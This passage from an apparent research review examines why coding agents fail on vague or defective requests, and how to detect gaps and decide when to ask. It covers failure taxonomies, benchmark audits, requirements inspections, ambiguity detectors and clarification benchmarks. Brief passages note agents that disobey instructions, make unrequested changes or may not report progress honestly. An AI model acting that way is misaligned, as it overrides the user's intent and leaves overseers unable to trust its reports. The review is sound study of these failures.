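An influential early figure comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed more than 200 runs of seven systems in which several agents divide up a task. Its taxonomy, MAST, sorts the failures into 14 types, grouped into three categories. The largest category, "specification issues", contains 41.77% of the failures.

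That number is easy to mistake for the share of failures that flawed requests cause. The category actually consists of these types:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| The system repeats steps it has already completed | 17.14% |
| It disobeys the task specification | 10.98% |
| It doesn't recognize when to stop | 9.82% |
| It loses the conversation history | 3.33% |
| An agent disobeys its assigned role | 0.50% |

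None of these types requires a defect in what the user wrote. Cemri and colleagues' use of "specification" includes how developers design the system, such as its roles and the order of work, and they mention ambiguous prompts as only one possible origin. The type closest to filling a gap in the requirements badly is proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification. It accounts for 11.65% of failures, but MAST lists it as a coordination problem between agents.

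Later studies use "specification" differently. In *Wink* (2026), "specification drift" means that the agent departed from its instructions or made unrequested changes. *Failure as a Process* (2026) does not use the word but has a similar problem with attribution. It groups wrong assumptions about the task and about the computer environment together as false premises, though a vague request could have led to the first kind.

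### Why the shares differ

Chat logs record only the problems that developers noticed and chose to mention. If a request doesn't define "inactive", the log contains no complaint when the agent guesses the meaning correctly, or when it guesses wrongly and nobody checks the code for months. Developers can also delete or rewrite code they dislike without saying so. It is easier for them to notice when an agent violates an explicit instruction, because they remember typing it.

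The filtering of the records may have widened this difference. Tang and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to treat an episode as something the developer visibly corrected. They listed the lack of such a correction as a reason to reject claims that an agent had misread the developer's intent, but not as a reason to reject claims that it had broken instructions. This rule removed about 2,700 records. Many were surely false alarms, since the first pass often objected to behavior that the developer had accepted. But the remaining sample may contain too few wrong guesses relative to broken instructions.

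The hidden tests in benchmarks check what the finished program does, but seldom whether the agent waited for approval, kept its change small or reported its progress honestly. They therefore miss many of the failures that developers complain about most.

Hidden tests can also depend on details that no user would mention. In one Django task, the request was to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test passes only if the fix returns the exact text "0-0-0", which is not in the request. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two models look for such tests and flagged a task only if both models found a problem. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had already screened for this problem, and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31%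 of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others.

Other audits find similar rates of defects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, and *TestJack* classifies 25.7% of the prompts in another benchmark, DeepSWE, as underspecified. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, engineers reviewed all 731 public tasks in the original benchmark. In 141 of them, the main defect was an unstated requirement, and in 15 it was a contradiction between the instruction and the tests. Contradictions are the less common problem here too, but they are far more common than in the chat logs.

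Experiments with a simulated user fall between logs and ordinary benchmarks. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) began each task with a vague request and had the simulated user reveal the rest while reviewing the agent's work. GPT-5.5 labeled the causes of 287 failed runs. Technical mistakes and requirements the agent forgot each made up about a third of the labels. About 14% were misunderstandings or bad assumptions, and about 12% were requirements the simulated user had failed to mention.

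So once the user supplies most of the missing information, more of the remaining failures come from the agent forgetting it or implementing it badly. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found a similar problem. Agents implemented newly requested behavior on the first attempt in 77.3% of cases, but 11.4% of the requirements that had already worked failed a later check.

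The table shows how little the main figures have in common.

| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Objections after an agent wrongly filled a gap in the request | 15.36% of episodes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Runs that first went wrong by missing a requirement | 24.5% to 46.0% of runs |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Misunderstandings and bad assumptions | About 14% of labels |
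| Cemri and colleagues | Disobedience, repetition, lost history and failure to stop | 41.77% of failures |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Tasks whose main defect was an unstated requirement in the tests | 19.3% of tasks |

Tang and colleagues' figure is the most relevant to everyday work with a developer watching, and it seems reasonable to read it as saying that between a seventh and a quarter of failures come from the specification. The share could be higher when an agent works alone for hours, because nobody is there to correct a wrong guess early. But unattended agents can also break more rules before anyone notices, so it is unclear from the logs which cause would grow faster.

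### Testing a cause by repairing the specification

A more direct way to test whether the specification caused a failure is to fix the specification and run the task again. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, a system of cooperating agents. They first asked it for a standard version of the word game Wordle with a daily five-letter word, and it wrote a game with a small fixed list of words. They then stated explicitly that the game must not have a fixed word bank and must choose a new word each day. The new program still had a fixed list, along with new errors, so the vague wording could not have been the only cause.

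The opposite happened with a task in SWE-Bench Pro. The agents had to write a scanner for installed Mac applications, and a hidden test expected the name "Sample" where the instruction pointed to "Sample.app". None of the agent configurations in the first audit passed. After engineers added the missing rule about removing ".app", all five systems in a later comparison solved the task. The audit reports that, of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every earlier configuration had failed on 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. Some of those systems are newer than the ones in the first audit, which may explain part of the improvement.

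Aggarwal and Hu left the agents' code unchanged and had a model relax the tests. Of 2,186 failed solutions to flagged tasks, 61% passed the relaxed tests. For comparison, they also forced the model to relax the tests for tasks that neither of the two judging models had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed. Some of the 61% may therefore be wrong solutions that passed only because the tests were weaker, but the difference suggests that many of the agents had written acceptable code.

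Chat logs rarely allow such a test, because they don't preserve the state of the project when the request was made. Tang and colleagues suggest recording snapshots of the project, mainly to reduce the number of undetermined causes. With a snapshot, researchers could also add the missing sentence to a real request, rerun the agent and see whether the developer's objection still applied.

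## Detecting defects before the work starts

Rerunning a task with a repaired specification can show what went wrong, but the manager wants to find the gap before the agent deletes her customers' accounts. Requirements engineers were reading specifications to find such gaps long before agents existed, and they have measured how many they miss.

### How many defects reviewers find

Many companies have a small team read a requirements document and list its faults before anybody writes code. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested whether the way people read affects how many faults they find. Their subjects were 48 graduate students in teams of three. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies and published it under the same main title.

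Each team inspected two documents, one for a water level monitor and one for a car's cruise control, with two hours of reading for each. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, all naturally occurring. Some reviewers received only a list of fault types. Others also had a checklist with questions such as what happens if input arrives faster than the system can process it. Reviewers in the remaining teams each followed a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing or ambiguous functions.

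The table gives the average share of known faults that a team reported, calculated from the individual team scores.

| Reading method | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| List of fault types only | 37% | 25% |
| Checklist | 33% | 16% |
| Scenarios | 51% | 38% |

Compared with the first two methods combined, scenarios raised the share of faults found from 35% to 51% for students and from 21% to 38% for professionals. The checklist was the industry standard, yet it didn't help either group. Scenarios did better even though they covered only about half as many faults as the checklist. The researchers' explanation is that a reviewer with one narrow job and a procedure for doing it leaves fewer gaps than several people who all look for everything.

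Meetings didn't help either. Professional teams found an additional 5.0% of the faults when they met to compare notes, but failed to report 6.7% that a member had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked reviewers out of reporting some faults and that reviewers forgot others.

The exact advantage of scenarios is uncertain. The professionals used each method in only four inspections, and most of the text was in a formal notation that few companies use. Lanubile and Visaggio repeated the experiment independently and got partly different results (*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, 1997). But even with the best method, three professionals missed most of the known faults, so a manager who rereads her own sentence once shouldn't expect to find everything.

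She could still use a similarly narrow procedure, such as asking a colleague to underline every word that selects records and write down the column and value that decide each case. The colleague would immediately find that they couldn't do this for "inactive", but might miss the problem if asked only to check the sentence for problems in general.

### Detectors that miss things

Checking a requirement with software takes less effort than having three people check it. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* describes a detector that flags requirement smells as soon as somebody writes a requirement. Femmer and colleagues found that some smells were hard to tell apart, and recommend the detector as a supplement to human review.

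Two measures describe how well any detector works. Recall is the share of real defects that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real defects:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP is the number of real defects that the detector flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of false alarms.

Daniel Berry has argued for years that recall matters far more than precision. In *Requirements for Tools for Hairy Requirements or Software Engineering Tasks*, he calls a task "hairy" if people can do it easily on a small scale but not on a large one. People need little help deciding whether one sentence is defective, but a lot of help finding every defective sentence in a large document. A detector that finds only some of them may therefore be useless.

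Suppose a project's instruction files contain 300 lines and four contradictions, and a detector finds three. Somebody still has to read all 300 lines to find the fourth, as they would without the detector. In his slides, Berry (2017) warns that such a tool can add to the analyst's work or create unjustified confidence in its output. *The case for dumb requirements engineering tools* (2012) likewise concludes that people may be better off doing some tasks entirely by hand.

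This argument is strongest when a missed defect could be disastrous and somebody is willing to read everything. But the professionals in the inspection experiment missed 62% of the known faults even with scenarios, so reading everything by hand is far from perfect recall either. With coding agents, often nobody would otherwise review the request at all. An imperfect detector is then an improvement, provided that people don't assume a request has no defects just because the detector flagged none.

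Berry (2026), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision*, favors accepting lower precision for higher recall when real defects are rare in a large body of text. This trade must have a limit, since a detector that flags every sentence, as some language models nearly do, has perfect recall but saves no work.

### Asking a model whether a request is clear

The simplest way to use a model as a detector is to ask it whether the request is clear. Larbi and colleagues did this with 300 original task descriptions and 300 that they had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

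MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TN is the number of clear descriptions that the model correctly labels as clear. A score of 1 means every answer is right, and 0 means the answers are no better than chance.

The seven models had MCCs between −0.06 and 0.47 on HumanEval and between −0.10 and 0.45 on MBPP. If a model produces false positives and false negatives equally often on balanced data, its MCC is twice its accuracy minus one. An MCC of 0.47 would then mean about 74% of its answers are correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

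Most of the models recognized contradictions best and ambiguities worst. When asked for explanations, they nearly always pointed to something irrelevant or gave an unclear answer. A person who received such a warning would know something might be wrong, but not what to change.

Some of the models' apparent false alarms may have been correct. The test counted every original description as clear, but Richter and Papadakis list 12 original MBPP descriptions that they consider ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. A model that flagged one of those defects would have lost points for it.

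The Orchid study shows more clearly how false alarms can make a detector useless. Yang and colleagues asked five models whether each requirement was ambiguous and, if so, why. Claude 3.5 flagged 97.0% of the HumanEval requirements with lexical ambiguity, but its precision was 50.8%, so about half of its flags were false alarms.

Claude 3.5's recall and precision imply that it flagged about 154 of the 164 clear requirements (94%) as ambiguous. A recall of 97.0% on the 164 ambiguous requirements means 159 correct flags. Those were 50.8% of all its flags, so it raised about 313 in total (159 / 0.508), and the other 154 were false alarms.

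Precision near 50% is about what a model would get on balanced data by flagging every requirement. The next table gives the share of HumanEval requirements that each model flagged. The figures for clear requirements come from the same calculation.

| Model | Clear | Lexical ambiguity | Syntactic ambiguity | Semantic ambiguity | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 94% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 96.9% | 98.8% |
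| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 82% | 87.8% | 80.5% | 85.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 78.7% | 68.9% | 67.7% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 78.0% | 71.3% | 65.2% | 88.4% |
| CodeLlama | 29% | 39.0% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 28.7% |

A flag is informative only if the model flags ambiguous requirements more often than clear ones. The largest difference in flagging rates is 25 percentage points, for DeepSeek-V3 on vagueness. Claude 3.5 flags syntactically ambiguous requirements just as often as clear ones.

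Precision would be even lower where ambiguous requests are rarer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous and a model flags requests at Claude 3.5's rates for lexical ambiguity. It would flag 97 ambiguous requests and 846 clear ones, so only about 10% of its warnings would be correct. Because 10% of all requests are ambiguous, a warning would give the user almost no new information.

The models also had trouble finding the source of an ambiguity. Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the checked BigCodeBench requirements with syntactic ambiguity, but in 73.2% of cases it failed to identify the ambiguous phrase. It identified only the phrase in 7.9% of cases and also gave plausible interpretations in another 17.1%. It did much better on lexical ambiguity in HumanEval, where it identified the phrase, with or without interpretations, in about 66% of cases. The paper's statement that localization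 rarely exceeds 23% understates how often the models found the phrase, because it excludes answers that also gave interpretations.

The newest model in this test dates from December 2024, and some current agents notice certain defects much more reliably, as Claude Code did with Xu and Wu's outdated instruction files. But every project in their experiment contained a conflict, so it couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

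### Detection by disagreement

A model's behavior may reveal more than its opinion of the request. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, assume that a model will turn a clear request into programs that behave alike, and an unclear one into programs that behave differently. Their example is "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't specify the order. The system handles such a request in five steps:

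1. A model writes a small set of difficult test inputs that suit the request.
2. Ordinary software creates many more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. This is faster and cheaper than having the model write them all.
3. The model writes several programs for the same request.
4. The system runs every program on the same inputs. If one returns [1, 2, 3] and another returns [3, 2, 1], it treats the request as ambiguous. If all the outputs match, it doesn't ask a question.
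5. For an ambiguous request, the model compares the conflicting programs and writes a question about the difference, here whether the order should be ascending or descending.

The system then adds the answer to the request and generates the final program. With ten human participants answering, this raised GPT-4's Pass@1 on a version of MBPP from 70.96% to 80.80%. With a simulated user answering, GPT-4's average over four benchmarks rose from 68.02% to 75.75%. These gains come from the whole procedure, including the answers, so they don't measure how accurately the system detects ambiguity.

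*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) expresses the detection rule as a formula. It groups programs that behave identically into clusters and calculates the semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of programs in cluster c. If all programs behave alike, the entropy is zero. If three of five sort in ascending order and two in descending order, it is 0.97.

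ClarifyGPT flags a request as ambiguous whenever the entropy is above zero, so ordinary coding errors can trigger it. If four programs are correct and the fifth has a bug, the entropy is 0.72 and the system generates a clarifying question about a clear request. The disagreements between programs for Orchid's original requirements showed that such errors are common enough to matter.

The method also depends on the test inputs. Suppose an agent writes two versions of the manager's cleanup script, one that checks the last login and one that checks any recent activity. Both select the same accounts if the test database contains no customers who connect only through their own programs. Whoever prepares the test data has to think of those customers, which the manager forgot to do.

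Model-written inputs have a similar weakness. Richter and Papadakis ran Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task instead of the benchmarks' own. The share of tasks where all programs agreed on a wrong answer rose by 3% to 14% in relative terms on most benchmarks, but fell by about half on LiveCodeBench.

### When the programs agree on a wrong answer

Looking for disagreement between programs doesn't reveal a defect when they all follow the same wrong interpretation, as happened in Richter and Papadakis' experiments with ambiguous wording. They call agreement on a defective request "semantic collapse", which is benign if the programs match what the user meant and detrimental if they don't.

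Comparing ten programs missed at least half of the defects that the researchers introduced into MBPP tasks. Some of those misses were harmless because the model had guessed correctly.

The researchers measured the harmful ones by running a procedure like ClarifyGPT's with GPT-4.1-mini and a simulated user. The table shows how often all the programs gave the same wrong answer at the start, so the system asked no questions. It also shows the pass rates before and after clarification.

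| Tasks | Wrong, with no question asked | Pass rate without questions | Pass rate after clarification | Pass rate with original wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 23.0% | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.3% | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 49.7% | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 11.0% | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 31.9% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

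Clarification recovered almost all of the loss on HumanEval, where the descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. On LiveCodeBench, the model failed most tasks even with the original wording, so many of its wrong agreements probably happened because the problems were hard.

Comparing programs revealed no defect in half of the contradictory tasks, apparently because the model chose one of the conflicting requirements and followed it in every program. Yet most of the models that Larbi and colleagues tested recognized contradictions more easily than other defects when asked directly. The two methods may therefore complement each other, although the experiments used different models.

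Asking one question didn't solve the problem either. After one round of clarification, the share of contradictory tasks on which the programs agreed on a wrong answer rose from 49.7% to 76.5%. This happens because the system asks only about points where the programs differ. If every program deletes accounts that the manager wanted to deactivate, but they handle a missing login date differently, the system will ask about the missing date. Once she answers, all the programs agree and the system stops asking.

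Generating more programs helps somewhat. On the original MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's programs agreed on a wrong answer in 19.6% of cases with five programs, 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. Raising the model's temperature setting from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes its output more varied, reduced the rate with ten programs from 15.1% to 10.3% without extra computation.

Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 once on all 378 tasks cost about $1.30, and generating ten programs per task cost $13.04. The researchers estimate a cost of over $391 for the 300 programs per task needed to make a missed interpretation unlikely. Each task requires a short function, and the approach would be far more expensive for an agent that has to explore a large project in every run.

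The manager could ask the agent for different interpretations instead of waiting for them to appear by chance. The agent could write three definitions of "inactive" and report how many accounts each selects in a read-only copy of the data. If one definition selects 1,204 accounts and another 310, she can see that she needs to define the word. The agent could still miss the interpretation she has in mind, and none of these experiments tested this method.

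### Writing out the requirements first

An agent can also turn a short request into an explicit specification before it changes any code. Having to fill in every heading of the specification can expose gaps that are easy to overlook in a sentence. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes such specifications for issues in existing projects.

One of its agents explores the codebase, following the connections between pieces of code. It then writes a requirements document under nine headings, including the steps to reproduce the problem, the expected behavior, the likely cause, and the functions that must keep working.

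In one example, a Django issue concerned compressed `.Z` files but didn't name their encoding. An ordinary agent assumed the name was "Z" and wrote an incorrect fix. REAgent's document included the missing file type, `application/x-compress`, and the same model then wrote a correct fix.

The system also tries to detect defects in its own document. A second agent uses the document to write a patch and ten test scripts. The document's quality score is the share of scripts that the patch passes. If the patch fails any of them, another agent looks for conflicts, omissions and ambiguities in the document and recommends changes. The system repeats this up to four times and keeps the patch from the highest-scoring document.

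Kuang and colleagues tested REAgent on 100 issues from each of three benchmarks. The table compares it with Trae-agent, the strongest of the five existing methods on average.

| Model and method | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Trae-agent | 28% | 35% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, REAgent | 37% | 46% | 21% |
| Qwen-Plus, Trae-agent | 17% | 24% | 5% |
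| Qwen-Plus, REAgent | 24% | 32% | 15% |

REAgent solved an average of 9.17 percentage points more issues than Trae-agent. The paper's headline improvement of 17.40%, also in percentage points, is an average over all five comparison methods, some of them much weaker. With DeepSeek-V3.2, REAgent cost $1.47 per solved issue, compared with $1.05 for Trae-agent.

Much of the gain seems to come from repeated attempts. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and only one iteration, REAgent solved 25.67% of the issues on average, about one point more than Trae-agent, though at roughly half the cost per solved issue. With four iterations, it solved 34.67%. Trae-agent's own feature for using extra computation was switched off, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of written requirements.

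The researchers also replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Change to REAgent | Average loss in issues solved |
|---|---|
| Find relevant code by keyword search instead of exploration | 9.50 points |
| Have a model judge the document instead of running tests | 7.67 points |
| Write the document without the nine headings | 3.33 points |
| Repair it from test results without diagnosing the defect type | 2.33 points |

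Finding the missing facts in the codebase helped more than organizing them under headings. Running code was also a better check than prompting a model to judge, which is consistent with the poor results of the recognition tests. Sorting defects into conflicts, omissions and ambiguities added little.

But even after four iterations, only 30.5% to 56.1% of the generated test scripts were correct, depending on the model and benchmark. The tests and the patch also come from the same document, so they can share its mistakes. If the document wrongly defines "inactive" as ninety days without a login, a patch can pass all ten tests by applying that definition. This is a form of the problem Richter and Papadakis found, because agreement between the patch and the tests doesn't show that either matches what the user wanted.

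REAgent also takes the original issue as the standard for its document. It counts a conflict when the document departs from the issue, and an omission when the document leaves out something in the issue. It has no check for an issue that is clearly written but describes the wrong change. For the manager's request, it might usefully discover from the code that some customers never log in by hand. But if nobody has recorded whether she wants to delete the accounts or only block them, the agent can only guess at that line of the document. The guess would at least be in plain English, where she could notice it before the agent runs anything.

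## When an agent should ask

An agent that notices two possible meanings of "remove" still has to decide whether to interrupt the manager. Asking takes some of her time now, but a wrong guess may take much more later. Decision theory has a standard way to compare the two, called the value of information.

### The value of an answer

Suppose a request has several plausible interpretations. Interpretation i has probability pᵢ, and L(a, i) is the loss if the agent takes action a when the user meant i. An agent that acts now must choose one action without knowing which interpretation is right, so the best it can do is minimize the expected loss. An agent that learns the answer first can choose the best action for the right interpretation. The value of the answer is the difference:

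V = min_a Σ pᵢ L(a, i) − Σ pᵢ min_a L(a, i)

The agent should ask if V is greater than c, the cost of interrupting the user.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the manager wants the accounts deleted and a 10% chance that she only wants their logins blocked. Answering a question would take her two minutes. For now, assume the agent can only delete the accounts or ask.

On the staging copy, somebody can restore deleted accounts in 10 minutes, so the expected loss from deleting is 0.1 × 10, or one minute. The second term of the formula is zero because the right action loses nothing. The answer is therefore worth one minute, and the agent shouldn't ask. On a production database without a backup, rebuilding the records might take 5,000 minutes, about two working weeks. The answer is then worth 0.1 × 5,000, or 500 minutes, and the agent should ask.

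If an agent has a 10% chance of being wrong, asking a two-minute question saves time on average when the mistake would waste more than 20 minutes. For the 5,000-minute mistake, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above one in 2,500. "Ask when you are unsure" is a poor rule because an agent can be equally unsure in two cases where a mistake would waste very different amounts of time. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested seemed to ignore that difference.

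### Alternatives to a question

Asking and guessing are not the only options. The agent can first inspect the project, which takes little or none of the manager's time. Suppose that earlier cleanup scripts delete accounts in 90% of companies where "remove" means delete, and in 20% of those where it means block. If the agent finds a script that deletes, the chance that she meant "block" falls from 10% to

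0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 2.4%

The expected loss from deleting falls to about a quarter of a minute on the staging copy, but it is still 120 minutes in production. Inspection can therefore be enough to settle a decision when a mistake would lose little time, but not when it would lose a lot.

The agent can also take a step that is easy to reverse. If it blocks the logins and the manager wanted the accounts deleted, she loses perhaps 10 minutes checking the result and rerunning the agent. The expected loss is 0.9 × 10, or nine minutes, compared with 500 for deleting. Blocking is therefore the better choice in production, even though it is probably not what she meant. Having the option to block also lowers the value of asking from 500 minutes to nine, which still justifies a two-minute question but makes it much less urgent.

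Finally, the agent can proceed and state its assumption: "I took 'remove' to mean blocking logins. I deleted nothing." If this cuts the time to correct a wrong guess from 10 minutes to two, the expected loss is 1.8 minutes, slightly less than the time lost to a question. The method works only if the message arrives before the assumption causes damage, so it suits blocking a login but not a deletion.

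### An older version of the rule

Researchers worked out rules like this one long before coding agents existed. In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied expected utility to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule the meetings it mentioned. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something and, based on that estimate, did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

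Horvitz compared four outcomes. The software acts (A) or doesn't (¬A), and the user has the goal (G) or doesn't (¬G). Each outcome has a utility u, and p is the probability of the goal. The software should act if

p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G) > p × u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A, ¬G)

An agent that can't ask should act only if the probability that the user wants the action is above a threshold p*, where the expected harms of acting and not acting are equal. If B is the harm from acting when the user doesn't want it and M is the harm from not acting when the user does, then p* = B / (B + M). For the production database, B is 5,000 minutes and M is 10 minutes, so the agent should delete only if it is more than 99.8% likely that the manager wants a deletion.

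Adding a two-minute question creates a range of probabilities in which asking is best:

| Chance that she meant "delete" | Staging copy | Production without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Block logins | Block logins |
| 20% to 80% | Ask | Ask |
| 80% to 99.96% | Delete | Ask |
| Above 99.96% | Delete | Delete |

Several of Horvitz's design principles carry over to coding agents. When the user's goal is uncertain, he recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. He also treated needless questions as a burden on the user. If a user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while, and it waited longer when the user was more likely to want help. A coding agent can't always withdraw its question, because it may be unable to finish without an answer.

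### Where the rule breaks

The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. An agent could estimate them by generating many programs and counting how often each interpretation appears, but a model often follows the same wrong interpretation in every program. Reaching the table's limit of 99.96% would take about 7,500 agreeing runs under the formula that Richter and Papadakis used. If the model never generates an interpretation, its estimated probability is zero, so it adds nothing to the calculated value of asking, however large the loss would be. The customers who connect only through their own programs are such a case.

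Errors in the estimated probability matter less when the possible loss is extreme. Suppose the real chance of a mistake is 10% but the agent estimates 1%. In production, the answer still seems worth 50 minutes, so the agent asks. If a mistake would lose 100 minutes, the answer seems worth one minute instead of 10, and the agent wrongly doesn't ask. For irreversible actions, it is safer to require confirmation whatever the estimate is.

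A question can also delay the work by far more than the two minutes it takes to answer. If the manager starts the agent at six in the evening and it stops with a question at ten past, she may not see the question until the next morning. The work then arrives a day late, which could matter before a Friday release. An agent can reduce the delay by asking everything it can before she leaves, and by continuing with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

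People also read questions less carefully when they get many of them, and applying the formula to each question separately leaves this out. Suppose an agent asks the manager 20 small questions a day, each of which takes two minutes of her time and saves her three. Together they save her 20 minutes. But if the habit of clicking "yes" gives her a 10% chance of misreading one important question that would have saved her 500 minutes, she loses 50 minutes on average. The small questions therefore leave her 30 minutes worse off, even though the formula justified asking each one.

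The formula also assumes that her answer is correct, which it may not be if she doesn't know what the retention rule requires.

### Ambig-SWE

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates three of the skills an agent needs to ask at the right time: noticing that information is missing, getting it by asking questions, and using the answers to solve the task. The study used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which often removed code snippets and error messages. Agents then worked on the shortened issues in OpenHands with a simulated user, also GPT-4o, that was given the full issue and the names of the files that needed changes.

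To measure how much the answers helped, the researchers first required the models to ask questions. All six models solved significantly more of the shortened issues than they did without asking, with relative gains of up to 74%. A gain of that size would take an agent from solving 23 issues in 100 to solving 40. With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the complete issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

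The gain shows that answers can be valuable, but these agents asked because the prompt required it. In the second experiment, agents could choose whether to ask. Each received either a complete or a shortened issue, and the prompt encouraged questions weakly, moderately or strongly. The table shows how often the agents asked, with shortened issues first and complete ones second. An ideal agent would always ask about shortened issues and never about complete ones, for a score of 100 / 0.

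| Model | Weak encouragement | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, even when the strongest prompt described them as critical to success. Llama asked about as often when nothing was missing as when something was. The same encouragement to ask helped Claude Sonnet 4 but made Deepseek-v2 ask less, so a team that changes models can't assume the instruction will work the same way.

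Vijayvargiya and colleagues rank the results by accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 comes first with 89%. Unlike a value-of-information calculation, accuracy treats a needless question and a missed one as equally bad. Suppose an agent is given 100 tasks, half of them with missing information, and the user spends two minutes on each task where the agent asks. Claude Sonnet 4 with strong encouragement would use 85 minutes of the user's time and miss nine gaps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 with moderate encouragement would use 115 minutes and miss between four and five. If each missed gap loses the user more than about seven minutes, Claude Sonnet 3.5 is the better agent despite its lower accuracy.

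The models are old, and the researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored longer before asking would have seemed not to notice that anything was missing. The shortened issues were also vaguer than most incomplete issues that people write, which should have made the gaps easier to notice. The two Sonnet models usually searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, partly about details they could have found in the code.

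### HiL-Bench

In Ambig-SWE, information is missing from the start. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests gaps that an agent usually discovers only after starting work. It adapts 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, in which the agent writes a query to answer a question. Each task has three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information. In one database task, the user wants to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is.

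The benchmark excludes any blocker that an agent could resolve by searching or by choosing a common default, such as three retries. Under the decision rule, an agent should always ask about the remaining blockers, because a guess would almost certainly be wrong and a wrong guess fails the task. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents recognize when they clearly should ask, but provides little evidence about how they handle close cases.

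Agents ask through a tool. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as the simulated user, gives the answer if a question targets a specific blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Here precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall the share of blockers that the agent resolves. The main measure combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent therefore can't score well by asking about everything. But Ask-F1 gives precision and recall the same weight on every task, regardless of how much harm a wrong guess would do.

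The next table gives the paper's results for four models, with database tasks first and software tasks second. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% / 67.3% | 5.3% / 2.0% | 14.0% / 23.5% | 55.3% / 56.5% | 1.0 / 1.5 |
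| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% / 67.3% | 17.3% / 1.3% | 22.7% / 27.0% | 54.3% / 52.3% | 1.7 / 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% / 84.7% | 35.3% / 5.3% | 59.2% / 36.2% | 35.6% / 47.5% | 6.6 / 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% / 69.1% | 39.3% / 9.4% | 61.2% / 34.6% | 54.3% / 26.3% | 4.5 / 4.7 |

The scores are low partly because an agent must resolve every blocker, so it can ask most of the right questions and still fail most tasks. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent blockers, it resolves all four in 14% of attempts and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

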